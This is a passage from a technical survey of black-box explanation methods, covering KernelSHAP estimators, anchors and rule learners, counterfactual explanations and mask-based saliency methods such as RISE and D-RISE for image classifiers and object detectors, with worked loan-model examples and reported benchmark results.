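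This is nearly the same regression as LIME's, and *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one of a family of methods that approximate a model in a chosen neighbourhood. The two neighbourhoods differ a great deal, because LIME's weights fall steadily as more features change, while KernelSHAP's are highest for sets that keep almost all or almost none of the features. With ten features, a set that keeps one gets 70 times the weight of a set that keeps five. A Shapley value therefore depends partly on inputs that share almost no feature values with the one being explained.

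In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) derived a variant of KernelSHAP that is provably unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average. They showed that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of sampled sets, so halving the typical error takes four times as many sets. In 250 runs of each version on one prediction from census data, the original KernelSHAP had almost no bias and much less variance than the variant, so they recommend the original. They also showed how to estimate the remaining uncertainty during a run, so that the analyst can stop at a chosen precision.

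Their other improvement was paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled set together with its complement, the set of all the other features. In the loan model, suppose the analyst has evaluated v with everything kept (0.9) and nothing kept (0.5), and can evaluate only two more sets. If these are "term only" and "applicant type only", both 0.5, the regression attributes 0 to the term, 0 to the applicant type and the whole 0.4 to savings. If the analyst instead pairs "term only" with "applicant type and savings", which gives 0.6, the regression gives the term its exact attribution, 0.15. A second pair makes the other two attributions exact as well.

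It was unclear why pairing works so well until *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explained it by splitting v into two parts. The even part has the same value for a set and its complement, while the odd part changes sign. The even part has no effect on Shapley values, because a feature's contribution to it in one order cancels its contribution in the reverse order. Pairing separates the two parts, so the even part can't distort the estimate. The PolySHAP paper adds that paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same estimates as a regression that includes every interaction between two features, without having to fit those interactions.

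Pairing also helps when the analyst samples whole feature orders. *Shapley Values* (2025) compared paired order sampling with paired KernelSHAP on an example with ten features. Order sampling gave the smaller error for the same number of draws. But each of its draws needed 20 evaluations, compared with two for KernelSHAP, so KernelSHAP was the better choice when evaluations made up most of the computation.

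### Estimators that need fewer queries

Later estimators either choose the sets more carefully or fit something more flexible than a linear function. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed only the sampling. Their Leverage SHAP draws sets of every size equally often, whereas KernelSHAP mostly draws very small and very large ones. They proved that a number of evaluations roughly proportional to d·log d is enough to bring the regression's error close to the best achievable. In their tests, Leverage SHAP's error averaged about half that of the KernelSHAP implementation in the standard SHAP software.

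*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) replaces the linear function with decision trees. Its method, Regression MSR, fits the trees to the sampled values of v and calculates the trees' Shapley values exactly. It then estimates the Shapley values of the trees' errors and adds them to the trees' Shapley values. Without this correction, the result could stay wrong no matter how many sets the analyst evaluated. Regression MSR's error was up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. When few sets were evaluated, the trees fitted poorly and KernelSHAP did better.

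OddSHAP, from the paper that explained paired sampling, fits only the odd part of v. It uses decision trees to find the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features and includes them in the regression. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues tested it on 30 predictions from each of eight models, with about 100 evaluations per feature. The table shows results for three of the models, with each estimator's mean squared error as a multiple of OddSHAP's.

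| Estimator | Film-review sentiment (14 features) | Health survey (79) | Crime rates (101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 13 | 60 | 21 |
| Leverage SHAP | 1.7 | 11 | 5.8 |
| Regression MSR | 0.7 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| OddSHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 |

OddSHAP's advantage is clearest when there are many features. With fewer than about ten evaluations per feature, it can't fit its regression and uses only the trees.

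All of these methods decide how to sample before seeing any results. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead chooses each new set by how much it should reduce the remaining uncertainty. This saves evaluations, but choosing the sets is slow, and one run of 2,048 evaluations could take 23 hours. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) made it 233 to 1,634 times faster, partly by modelling only the odd part of v. It matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations.

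Whether that saves time depends on how long each model evaluation takes. When an evaluation took a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner than ShapleyOG. When it took a tenth of a second or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate than every non-adaptive competitor for the same total time. The older estimators still did better on a few models with twenty features or fewer.

These gains reduce only sampling error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that KernelSHAP still depends on how the analyst replaces features, and so do its successors. With a dozen features or fewer, the analyst can often evaluate every set of features and needs no estimator.

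### Versions of SHAP that read the model

Some SHAP methods are not model-agnostic. TreeSHAP uses the splits and final values of a decision tree to calculate exact Shapley values without going through every set of features. Linear SHAP calculates them directly from a linear model's coefficients. Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network, which is fast but only approximate.

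There is little reason to use anything slower than TreeSHAP for a tree model. TreeSHAP and a complete KernelSHAP run give the same numbers if they use the same replacement rule and reference data. The benchmark above therefore used TreeSHAP to compute the correct values for the tree models. Regression MSR and OddSHAP also use trees, but they are still model-agnostic because they only inspect trees they have fitted themselves.

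### Which question each method answers

LIME suits questions about which features matter for inputs similar to the one being explained. It is most useful for texts and images with hundreds of parts, where a reader needs a short list, and for finding obvious faults, such as a classifier relying on the word "Posting". The analyst should be able to say what counts as similar and should check that the ranking holds when the kernel width changes.

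Shapley values suit questions about how much each feature contributed to a difference, such as why a business scored 0.4 more than the average applicant. The contributions add up to that difference, and they are on the same scale for every applicant if the model and reference data are the same. When features interact, the largest interaction scores should appear alongside the Shapley values.

Neither method reliably shows how the model treats other inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves that SHAP values narrow down a decision tree's other predictions if the recipient knows that the tree is shallow, but not if the tree could have any depth.

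Our applicant may just want to know how a short loan would change the score. It would fall by 0.6, which a single query to the model shows. Neither the term's Shapley value, 0.15, nor its LIME coefficient, which can be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, gives this answer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) recommends first deciding what the user needs to find out, because repeated queries aimed at that question can work better than any attribution.

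## Explaining one prediction with a rule or a counterfactual

Feature scores don't show an approved applicant which facts were enough for approval, or a refused applicant what to change. To find which facts were enough, the analyst can look for an anchor, a rule such as "long term and business" under which the model almost always makes the same decision. A refused applicant needs a counterfactual, an altered application that the model would approve, and the analyst can look for one of these too.

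### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, judge a rule by two numbers. Let x be the explained input, z a randomly drawn altered input, f the model's decision and A a set of conditions that x meets. Then

precision(A) = P[ f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A ]

coverage(A) = P[ z meets A ]

A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold, usually 0.95. If several rules qualify, the one with the largest coverage is best because it applies to the most inputs. For the business with savings that asks for a long loan, the rules compare as follows.

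| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1 |
| Any one of the three | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Savings and one other | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Long term and business | 1 | 1/4 |
| All three | 1 | 1/8 |

The best anchor is "long term and business". Anchors also distinguish between the two lenders whose Shapley values were identical. The second lender approves anyone with at least two of the three favourable values, so "savings and business" is also an anchor for that lender. For the first lender, its precision is only 1/2.

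A model with many features has too many possible rules to test, and the analyst can only estimate each rule's precision by sampling. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore build rules up step by step:

1. Start with no conditions and form candidates by adding one condition that x meets.
2. Draw altered inputs that meet the candidates, query the model and estimate each precision. An algorithm named KL-LUCB concentrates the queries on close contests. It samples the leading candidates and their strongest rivals until it can separate them within a set tolerance.
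3. Keep the ten best candidates, add another condition to each and repeat.
4. Accept a rule once the lower confidence limit of its precision passes the threshold, and return the accepted rule with the largest coverage.

The loan model shows why the search keeps several candidates. Each single condition has a precision of 1/2, so a search that kept only one might keep the savings condition by chance and then need all three conditions to reach a precision of 1. A search that keeps two candidates always keeps the term or the applicant type, so it finds the shorter rule at the next step. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the default software looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the largest coverage, because coverage can be slow to compute.

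### Narrow rules, unrealistic samples and conflicts

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on data about income, reoffending and loans, with three kinds of model. They simulated a user who applied each anchor to every new person who met its conditions. This user predicted the model's decision correctly in 93% to 99.7% of cases, compared with 66% to 81% for a user who applied LIME's scores to everyone. But the average anchor covered only 1.1% to 28.6% of new people.

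The same trade-off appeared when 26 students predicted the models' decisions and could answer "I don't know". After seeing one anchor for the income model, they made predictions in only 43% of cases, but all of those predictions were correct. After seeing one LIME explanation, they made predictions in 89% of cases, and 68% of those were correct. After a second explanation, the two methods gave about the same accuracy on this dataset.

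Anchors are narrowest near the decision boundary. The model gave one man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country. A rule this long shows that the decision was close, but it applies to hardly anyone else.

Precision also depends on how the analyst samples. For tables, the method uses marginal replacement, so it may test a rule on impossible inputs. In the loan data with the copied savings column D, the model that adds 0.4·(S − D) to the score approves every real applicant who meets the rule "long term, business and D = +1". But half of the samples used to test the rule have S = −1 and score −0.1, so its estimated precision is 1/2. The analyst can catch this error by checking the rule on real cases, if enough of them meet it.

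*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) reports a much stricter test on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. A logic solver searched for any input that met an anchor's conditions but got a different prediction. It found one for 3% of the anchors on the loan data, 80.5% on the income data and 99.7% on a German credit dataset. An anchor therefore doesn't guarantee the prediction, but a rule with 95% precision allows exceptions, and the solver treated every combination of values as possible. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) describes such failures as unsurprising, because the rules are meant to hold only locally.

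*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) provides stronger evidence against Anchors because it measured precision directly. It found that Anchors could not produce rules that were both precise and short for decision trees, whether the samples followed the training data or were uniform. On one dataset, an average of less than 20% of the features in a rule were on the path the tree followed to its prediction, although fixing the features on that path is always enough to guarantee the prediction.

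Two anchors can also contradict each other, though Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) repeated the original experiments with four kinds of model on the same three datasets. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, it found anchors with opposite predictions that could apply to the same input. Between 0.25% and 9.38% of the pairs with opposite predictions overlapped in this way. Because an overlap need not contain any real person, these figures don't show how often people would receive contradictory rules. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest raising the required precision if conflicts occur, but *ReasonX* (2026) found across 100 test cases that this reduces coverage.

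### Rules learned from a neighbourhood

Anchors queries the model again for every candidate rule, while other methods query it once on a set of similar inputs and learn rules from its predictions. One of these is LORE, which Guidotti and colleagues introduced in 2018. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines inputs, to create similar inputs on both sides of the decision boundary, and then fits a decision tree to the model's predictions for them. The branch that matches the explained input gives a rule for its prediction, and branches with the opposite prediction show which changes to the input would reverse it.

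LACE, a method by Pastor and Baralis, uses real neighbours to avoid combinations that never occur. Pastor (2021), in *Pattern-based algorithms for Explainable AI*, describes how it takes the K training cases nearest to the input, labels them with the model's decisions and learns if-then rules from them. It keeps the rules that the input satisfies. For the set of features R in each rule, it then calculates

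δ(R) = f(x) − E[ f(x with the features in R replaced) ]

where f is now the model's score. This is the joint effect of several values. For the approved applicant, replacing the term and the applicant type together lowers the score by 0.3, no more than replacing either one alone, so the joint effect avoids the double counting of one-at-a-time removal.

Joint effects are even more useful when an input meets two conditions that are each enough for its prediction. Pastor trained a neural network on artificial data in which the class is 1 if a equals b or if e equals 1. For an input that met both conditions, removing any single value had little or no effect, because the other condition still held. Removing a, b and e together changed the prediction sharply.

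LACE tests only single features, the sets named in the rules, and the union of those sets, rather than every combination. It also uses the union's joint effect to choose K. If replacing the union lowers the score by nearly as much as replacing everything, the rules include the features that matter locally. Otherwise, LACE tries a larger neighbourhood. Pastor accepted a gap of 0.02 between the two drops in score. With the rule "long term and business", the loan model has a gap of 0.1, because savings affect the score but not the decision. More neighbours would not close this gap, since LACE learns its rules from decisions.

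ReasonX extracts its rules from a single decision tree that imitates the model, and was ten to a hundred times faster than Anchors. Its rules were longer, but on average more precise and more general. It sometimes returned no rule because the tree was not confident enough, which may have improved these averages. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) uses a solver to find the best rule of limited length for a sample of the model's answers. These rules had a precision above 80% on 20 of 25 benchmarks, and smaller errors than the rules from Anchors.

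### Counterfactuals

A business with savings that asks for a short loan, the applicant (−1, +1, +1), scores 0.3 and is refused. Changing either the term or the applicant type raises the score to 0.9, while removing the savings lowers it to 0.1. The nearest approved applications therefore differ from this one in a single feature.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for the altered input x′ that minimizes

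λ·[f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the score the analyst wants, d is a distance, and λ sets how much reaching the score matters compared with staying close. They increase λ until the score is close enough to y′. If the analyst sets y′ at the approval threshold of 0.5, the formula favours changing nothing, because the squared error is 0.16 for an application that scores 0.9 but only 0.04 for the refused one. A target of 0.9 avoids this.

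Which changes count as small depends on how distance is measured. In raw units, a change of ten years in age would count the same as a change of ten dollars in savings. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, the distance from the median within which half the data lie. They then add up the results, which tends to favour changing few features. Günther and colleagues point out that software usually relies on heuristic search, so the counterfactual it returns may not be the nearest one.

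Even a well-scaled distance doesn't measure how hard a change is for a person. The analyst has to add constraints, for example that nobody can change their birthplace and that age can only increase. If our business cannot apply as a private person, a longer term is the only single change that works. If it also needs a short loan, no permitted change would get it approved, and the lender should tell the business that.

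An applicant may find one suggested change impractical, so it helps to offer several. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) introduced DiCE, which searches for a set of counterfactuals that are close to the input but different from each other. It rewards variety with the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + the distance between two counterfactuals). For two counterfactuals at distance D, this equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical. If distance is the number of features that differ, "change the term" and "change the applicant type" are at distance 2 and score 0.89.

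These two suggestions don't work if the applicant combines them, though. A private person with savings who asks for a long loan still scores 0.3. A list of alternatives therefore has to make clear that each one was tested separately.

### When the advice stops working

A counterfactual is a single point, but people rarely arrive at exactly that point. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old whose bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She saves $5,000 a year and returns at 34. The bank's model would have approved her at 32 with $14,000, but it might not approve her at 34 with the same balance. It might even refuse someone who has saved more than the advice required. The paper shows such a reversal in a random forest that predicts income, where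 increasing working hours beyond the suggested number undoes the favourable prediction.

A counterfactual can also fail when changing one feature changes another. Suppose our lender offers private customers only long loans. The advice to apply as a private person assumed that the term would stay short, but the term would change too, and the score would return to 0.3. The distance formula does not account for this, because it treats each feature as if the applicant could change it alone. The analyst needs to know how changing one feature affects the others, and then query the model on the application that would result.

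### A region in place of a point

Günther and colleagues propose stating the range of inputs over which a counterfactual's advice holds. They also prove that counterfactuals without such a region of stability are uninformative about complex models. In one example, they trained a decision tree on German credit data and explained one of its refusals. The advice was to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks, provided the applicant did not also open a checking account, a condition few applicants would have guessed. The applicant's housing made no difference, but a new job or more dependants could change the decision.

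They obtained this region from the tree. Each split on the path to the counterfactual limits one feature, and together the limits form a box in which the prediction stays the same. Outside the box, the prediction may change. They also calculated which similar applicants could follow the same advice, so that the explanation covers more than one person.

This procedure needs access to the tree. An analyst who can only query the model can search for an anchor around the counterfactual, but sampling gives only a high probability that the advice holds throughout the region. For the business that switches to a long loan, the anchor is again "long term and business". The business can spend its savings before it reapplies and still get the loan, but it must apply as a business.

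## Explaining image classifiers and object detectors

A single pixel, unlike a field in a loan application, means little by itself, and changing one of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph rarely affects what a classifier recognizes. To explain an image model, analysts therefore hide whole regions and summarize the effects in a saliency map, a heat map that shows the attribution given to each part of the image. LIME hides patches of similar pixels, while RISE hides random blocks. Successors to RISE extend the idea to object detectors, which find and label many objects in one picture.

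### RISE: the average score when a pixel is visible

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, explain one class probability in four steps:

1. Draw a coarse grid, for example 7 by 7 cells. Set each cell to 1 with probability p, usually one-half, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, blending the edges of neighbouring cells, and cut out an image-sized piece at a random offset. This mask M has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
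3. Multiply the image by the mask, which turns the hidden parts black, and query the model for the probability of the class.
4. Repeat with N masks and add them up, weighting each mask by the probability that the model returned.

For a pixel λ of the image I, the saliency is

S(λ) = [ 1 / (N·E[M]) ]·Σ f(I × Mᵢ)·Mᵢ(λ)

where f is the class probability, the sum runs over the masks, and E[M] is the average mask value, which equals p. A mask that hides the pixel has the value 0 there and adds nothing to the sum. If we ignore the blended edges, S(λ) is therefore the mean probability over the masks that leave the pixel visible, as Covert and colleagues point out.

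RISE uses a coarse grid because masking each pixel separately would allow 2^50,176 masks, and small scattered changes can make a classifier's output jump for no meaningful reason. A 7 by 7 grid still has 2^49 patterns, far too many to try, so RISE samples them. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, both standard networks.

In the loan model, suppose a business with savings asks for a long loan. If each of its three features is kept with probability one-half and the score is averaged over the possible values of the hidden features, the mean score is 0.70 when the term is kept, 0.70 when the applicant type is kept, and 0.675 when savings are kept. A feature that the model doesn't use would get 0.625, the mean over all sets of kept features. Only the differences within a RISE map are therefore informative, and a value of 0.70 does not mean that the feature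 contributed 0.70 to the score. Subtracting the mean score when each feature is hidden gives 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, which are also the Shapley values in this model.

Even irrelevant pixels have a high score, so sampling error shows up as speckle across the background. Petsiuk and colleagues found that some of their maps stayed noisy despite thousands of masks, especially when objects in an image varied in size.

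The RISE paper compares saliency maps using deletion and insertion tests. The deletion test removes the highest-scored pixels first and measures the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed, so a lower score is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores those pixels first, so a higher score is better. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion. LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694, and Grad-CAM, a model-specific method that uses gradients, scored 0.123 and 0.677. RISE used 8,000 queries per image and LIME used 1,000, so the extra queries may explain part of RISE's lead over LIME.

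The maps can also show which part of an image led to a mistake. ResNet50 predicted a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep, while the map for "sheep" highlighted the white ones. Any numerical output can serve as the weight, so Petsiuk and colleagues also explained a captioning model, using the probability of the next word. They obtained separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in the same caption.

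### Why a detector needs more than a class score

A detector such as YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN produces many proposals, each with the corners of a box and a probability for every class. Some detectors add an objectness score, the probability that the box contains an object of any kind. The detector then discards low-scoring proposals and near-duplicates and returns the rest.

RISE needs one number for each masked image, but a detector outputs a list of proposals. Suppose we want to know why a detector found a particular dog. On a masked image, the detector may shift the box to the left, keep the box but label it a cat, or find only a second dog nearby. In the last case, the highest "dog" probability in the image stays high even though the detector no longer detects the dog we asked about.

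In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) saw this problem when they applied Grad-CAM to YOLOv3. The map for one person also highlighted other people. Their method, D-RISE, replaces the class probability with a measure of how well the detector still finds the same object.

### D-RISE step by step

1. Write the detection to explain as a target, consisting of its box, an objectness of 1 and a probability of 1 for its class.
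2. Make random masks as in RISE and run the detector on every masked image.
3. Compare each proposal with the target by calculating

   similarity = box overlap × class similarity × objectness

4. Take the highest similarity among the proposals as the weight of the mask.
5. Multiply each mask by its weight and add up the results.

The box overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Class similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of class probabilities, which is 1 if all the probability in both is on the same class. Objectness is the proposal's own score, and the analyst leaves it out for detectors that don't produce one.

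Suppose one mask leaves two proposals near the dog:

| Proposal | Box overlap | Class similarity | Objectness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.504 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The mask gets the weight 0.504. Proposal B is more certain to be a dog, but its box fits badly. Multiplying the three factors lets one low factor pull down the whole score. Averaging them would have given both proposals 0.8.

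Because we take the maximum, another mask that destroys proposal A but leaves B unchanged lowers the weight only from 0.504 to 0.45, the value for B. The region that A depended on then looks nearly irrelevant. This is reasonable if we want to know what the detector needs to find the dog at all, but it can hide why the detector drew this particular box.

The detector needs to process each masked image only once, even if the analyst wants maps for every object, because only the comparison in step 3 depends on the target. With 5,000 masks on a 16 by 16 grid, Petsiuk and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on the graphics processor they used.

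### The evidence for D-RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE with two model-specific methods on YOLOv3's detections in a standard set of photographs. They evaluated the methods with deletion, insertion and the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a map lies on the object. People had marked the objects with boxes and with exact outlines.

| Test | D-RISE | Gradients | Grad-CAM |
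|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, boxes (higher is better) | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Pointing game, outlines (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.562 | 0.456 | 0.405 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

D-RISE and the gradient method are nearly tied on deletion, despite the wide gap between them in the pointing game. D-RISE has a clearer lead on insertion. However, the gradient method and Grad-CAM explained only the class probability of a detection, while the deletion and insertion tests measured the full similarity score, which D-RISE also uses to weight its masks. The comparison shows that explaining the class probability alone is not enough for a detector, but it is weaker evidence on whether random masks are better than gradients.

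Another experiment tested whether D-RISE could identify a planted cause of detection errors. The researchers added a coloured dot at a corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the training photographs, then trained YOLOv3 on the result. The detector came to rely on the dots. On ordinary photographs, its average precision fell by about 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, while other categories were unaffected. When the researchers placed a dot on empty background, the detector reported a hydrant there, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. This is good evidence of faithfulness because we know what caused the error. However, the researchers illustrated the result with selected images, and a small dot is easy for a random mask to hide.

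D-RISE can also explain missed detections, because the target doesn't have to come from the detector. YOLOv3 missed a backpack in one photograph. When the researchers entered the correct box and label as the target, the map highlighted the backpack's straps. The detector had apparently responded to the straps but lost the backpack at a later stage, for instance when it discarded overlapping proposals. If the map had shown no relevant region, the more likely explanation would be that the detector had never learned to recognize such a backpack.

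When the detector mislabels an object, the analyst can make one map for the correct label and one for the label the detector gave, and subtract one from the other. In one photograph, the detector labelled a television as a microwave, and the difference between the maps showed that the error came from the television's surroundings.

Petsiuk and colleagues also ran a user study on 242 objects that both YOLOv3 and a smaller, less accurate version had detected correctly. Participants saw a D-RISE map from each detector and chose the better one. They preferred the map from the more accurate detector in 50% of answers and the other map in 27%. The study measured how plausible the maps seemed, since participants couldn't see what either detector had used.

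### From one detection to a whole class

An analyst can describe how the detector handles a class of objects by averaging many maps, each of which explains one detection. Petsiuk and colleagues cropped every detected object of a class with some of its surroundings, scaled the crops to the same size and averaged their maps.

The average map for sinks was bright above the box, where the tap usually is. Annotators had left the tap outside the box in the training photographs, but the detector had learned to use it. For people, the upper body mattered most. For the detector trained with dots, the average map for hydrants had a bright spot at the top-left corner, so an auditor could have suspected the fault before seeing a false detection.

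An average map can blend different patterns, just as the average effect of the loan term does. The average map for giraffes combines those facing left with those facing right. When the researchers grouped similar maps before averaging, these mirror images fell into separate groups. They also averaged the maps for small, medium and large snowboards separately, which describes three subgroups instead of the whole class. These averages cover only objects that the detector found, so they can't show why it misses others.

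### Later methods that still use only queries

A single grid doesn't suit every object. In one photograph in *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023), D-RISE with a 16 by 16 grid produced a better map for a baseball bat than for a person. A finer grid can outline smaller details, but it needs more masks to suppress the speckle. Most later query-only methods therefore change the masks.

*Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (Truong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced D-CLOSE, which hides patches of similar pixels instead of grid cells. It divides the image at five scales, from 150 patches to 2,400, and tests 800 masks at each scale. Random masks show some pixels more often than others, so D-CLOSE corrects for this by dividing each pixel's total by the sum of its mask values. It then fuses the five maps, starting with A = (S₁ + S₂)·S₂, where S₁ and S₂ are the maps for the two coarsest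 scales. It adds the next finer map to A, multiplies the result by that map, and repeats this until it has used all five.

D-CLOSE took 70 seconds per object, compared with 99 for D-RISE, partly because it used 4,000 masks instead of 5,000. Truong and colleagues also measured what each step added. The second column below gives the share of the map's saliency inside the object's box, and the third gives the insertion score minus the deletion score. Higher is better for both.

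| Method | Saliency inside the box | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 11.2% | 76.9% |
| Patches at five scales | 12.3% | 87.3% |
| With correction for uneven masks | 13.4% | 87.4% |
| With fusion (full D-CLOSE) | 35.5% | 88.1% |

Almost all of the gain in the third column comes from the new masks. Fusion nearly triples the share of saliency inside the box but adds less than one point to the faithfulness score, so it mostly makes the map look cleaner. The drawback of multiplying the maps is that a pixel's value is no longer an average detection score. The comparison used one D-RISE grid for objects of every size. Truong and colleagues regard the need to adjust the grid as a weakness of D-RISE, but an analyst who knows the size of the predicted box could choose a suitable one.

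The sliding window is a simpler alternative that moves a square across the image, hiding one part at a time. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) compared it with D-RISE and a method that uses patches at several scales. The sliding window had the best average on almost every measure, but the averages left out cases where it produced no explanation. On photographs of people working with robots, it failed for large objects such as the people, presumably because one small square doesn't hide enough of a person to change the detection. D-RISE produced a map for every detection.

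BODEM, described in *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025), needs less information from the detector. It masks the image hierarchically, from large areas down to smaller ones, and uses only the coordinates of the boxes the detector returns. It therefore suits commercial systems that return boxes without probabilities, but it can't detect a change of label. If hiding the television's surroundings changed the label from "microwave" back to "television" and left the box in place, BODEM would record no effect.

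Hiding whole objects makes the explanation easier to state in words. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) compares three ways to hide an object from models that answer questions about images. A mask that follows the outline exactly can leave a recognizable silhouette. A rectangular mask removes the silhouette but often covers parts of neighbouring objects, so part of the measured effect comes from hiding them. The paper proposes a rectangle that leaves the neighbours visible where they overlap it. All three methods need another program to outline the objects first, and they can't attribute the answer to anything that program has not outlined, such as part of an object.

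*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, which replaces averaging with a search for a small set of regions that is enough for the prediction. TRACE draws masks that each keep exactly k regions and queries the model with everything else hidden. It keeps the best masks and draws the next round mainly from regions that occur often in them. This takes fewer queries than a full greedy ranking, which adds the most helpful region one at a time and needs 2,080 queries for an image with 64 regions. Applying a single TRACE mask corrected 94% of one model's wrong answers to questions about images and 96% of another's.

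Like an anchor, TRACE looks for sufficient evidence, but it tests each set of regions against one fixed background instead of many alternatives. Its search for the highest score could therefore settle on a piece of the image that scores highly by accident. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues noted in the RISE paper that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. High insertion scores are also weaker evidence that TRACE works well, because it searches for masks that score highly when inserted. Gu and colleagues tested TRACE on classifiers and models that answer questions about images. To explain a detector this way, an analyst would need a score such as D-RISE's similarity.

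All of these methods are slow compared with one that has access to the detector's internals. Zhao and Chan's ODAM uses gradients and takes about 2 milliseconds per detection, while D-RISE took about three minutes per image on the same kind of detector. ODAM also gives separate maps for the class and for each edge of the box, whereas D-RISE combines class and box information in one map. However, an analyst who has stored the detector's responses could reweight the same D-RISE masks by box overlap alone or class similarity alone, without new queries.

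### Scrambling the detector

If a map depends on what the detector has learned, replacing the detector's weights with random numbers should change the map. Petsiuk and colleagues report that D-RISE maps became unintelligible in this test, and Truong and colleagues report that a D-CLOSE map moved to another region. Methods that only query the detector can pass this test easily, because their maps depend only on the detector's outputs, and random weights change those outputs.

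Model-specific methods can fail more easily. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four gradient-based methods on three detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They scrambled the detectors' weights and scored the maps for 15 images, taking points off for faults such as tracing edges or showing artefacts. A higher score meant the map was more sensitive to the weights. With every method, EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with two methods but only 1 with the other two, whose maps showed a checkerboard pattern.

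The result therefore depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. Fifteen images scored by eye are too few for a firm ranking, but they show that a method can pass on one detector and do badly on another. In a second test, the researchers trained SSD on sonar images of marine debris with random labels and noisy boxes. The maps changed for every method, though for some objects only in brightness and texture. The researchers did not test D-RISE.

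### Deletion scores rise with detection strength

Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, examined whether D-RISE maps are equally faithful in different driving conditions. The study used D-RISE to explain YOLOv8s's detections of 300 pedestrians from each of two datasets filmed from moving vehicles, PIE and JAAD. For each pedestrian, it cropped the image to about three times the height and width of the bounding box and made five maps with 2,000 masks each. Cropping concentrates the masks around the pedestrian, but the maps can't show causes outside the crop.

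Lower deletion scores indicate more faithful maps, so the maps at first seem least faithful for the pedestrians that the detector is most confident about. In PIE, the average score was 0.083 for the third of pedestrians with the lowest detector confidence and 0.200 for the third with the highest. In JAAD, the averages were 0.039 and 0.161.

Much of this follows from how the deletion score is calculated. The score is the area under a curve that starts at the detector's response to the unaltered crop. If one response starts at 0.8 and another at 0.2, and both fall in the same proportions, the first curve has four times the area of the second, even though the two maps are equally good. Over all 600 pedestrians, the deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the starting response (1 would mean identical rankings), with 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD. The correlation was also high for EigenCAM,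 a model-specific method, at 0.74, so the problem seems to come from the test rather than from D-RISE.

Florez-Zela therefore sorted pedestrians into five groups by starting response and compared them only within each group. The deletion score was still higher in PIE than in JAAD in the three middle groups, by 0.034 to 0.048, but did not clearly differ in the weakest and strongest groups. Dividing each curve by its starting response gave the same result in the middle groups but became unstable for weak detections. The remaining gap may mean that the maps are less faithful in PIE, although the size of the pedestrians or how much of them is visible could also contribute.

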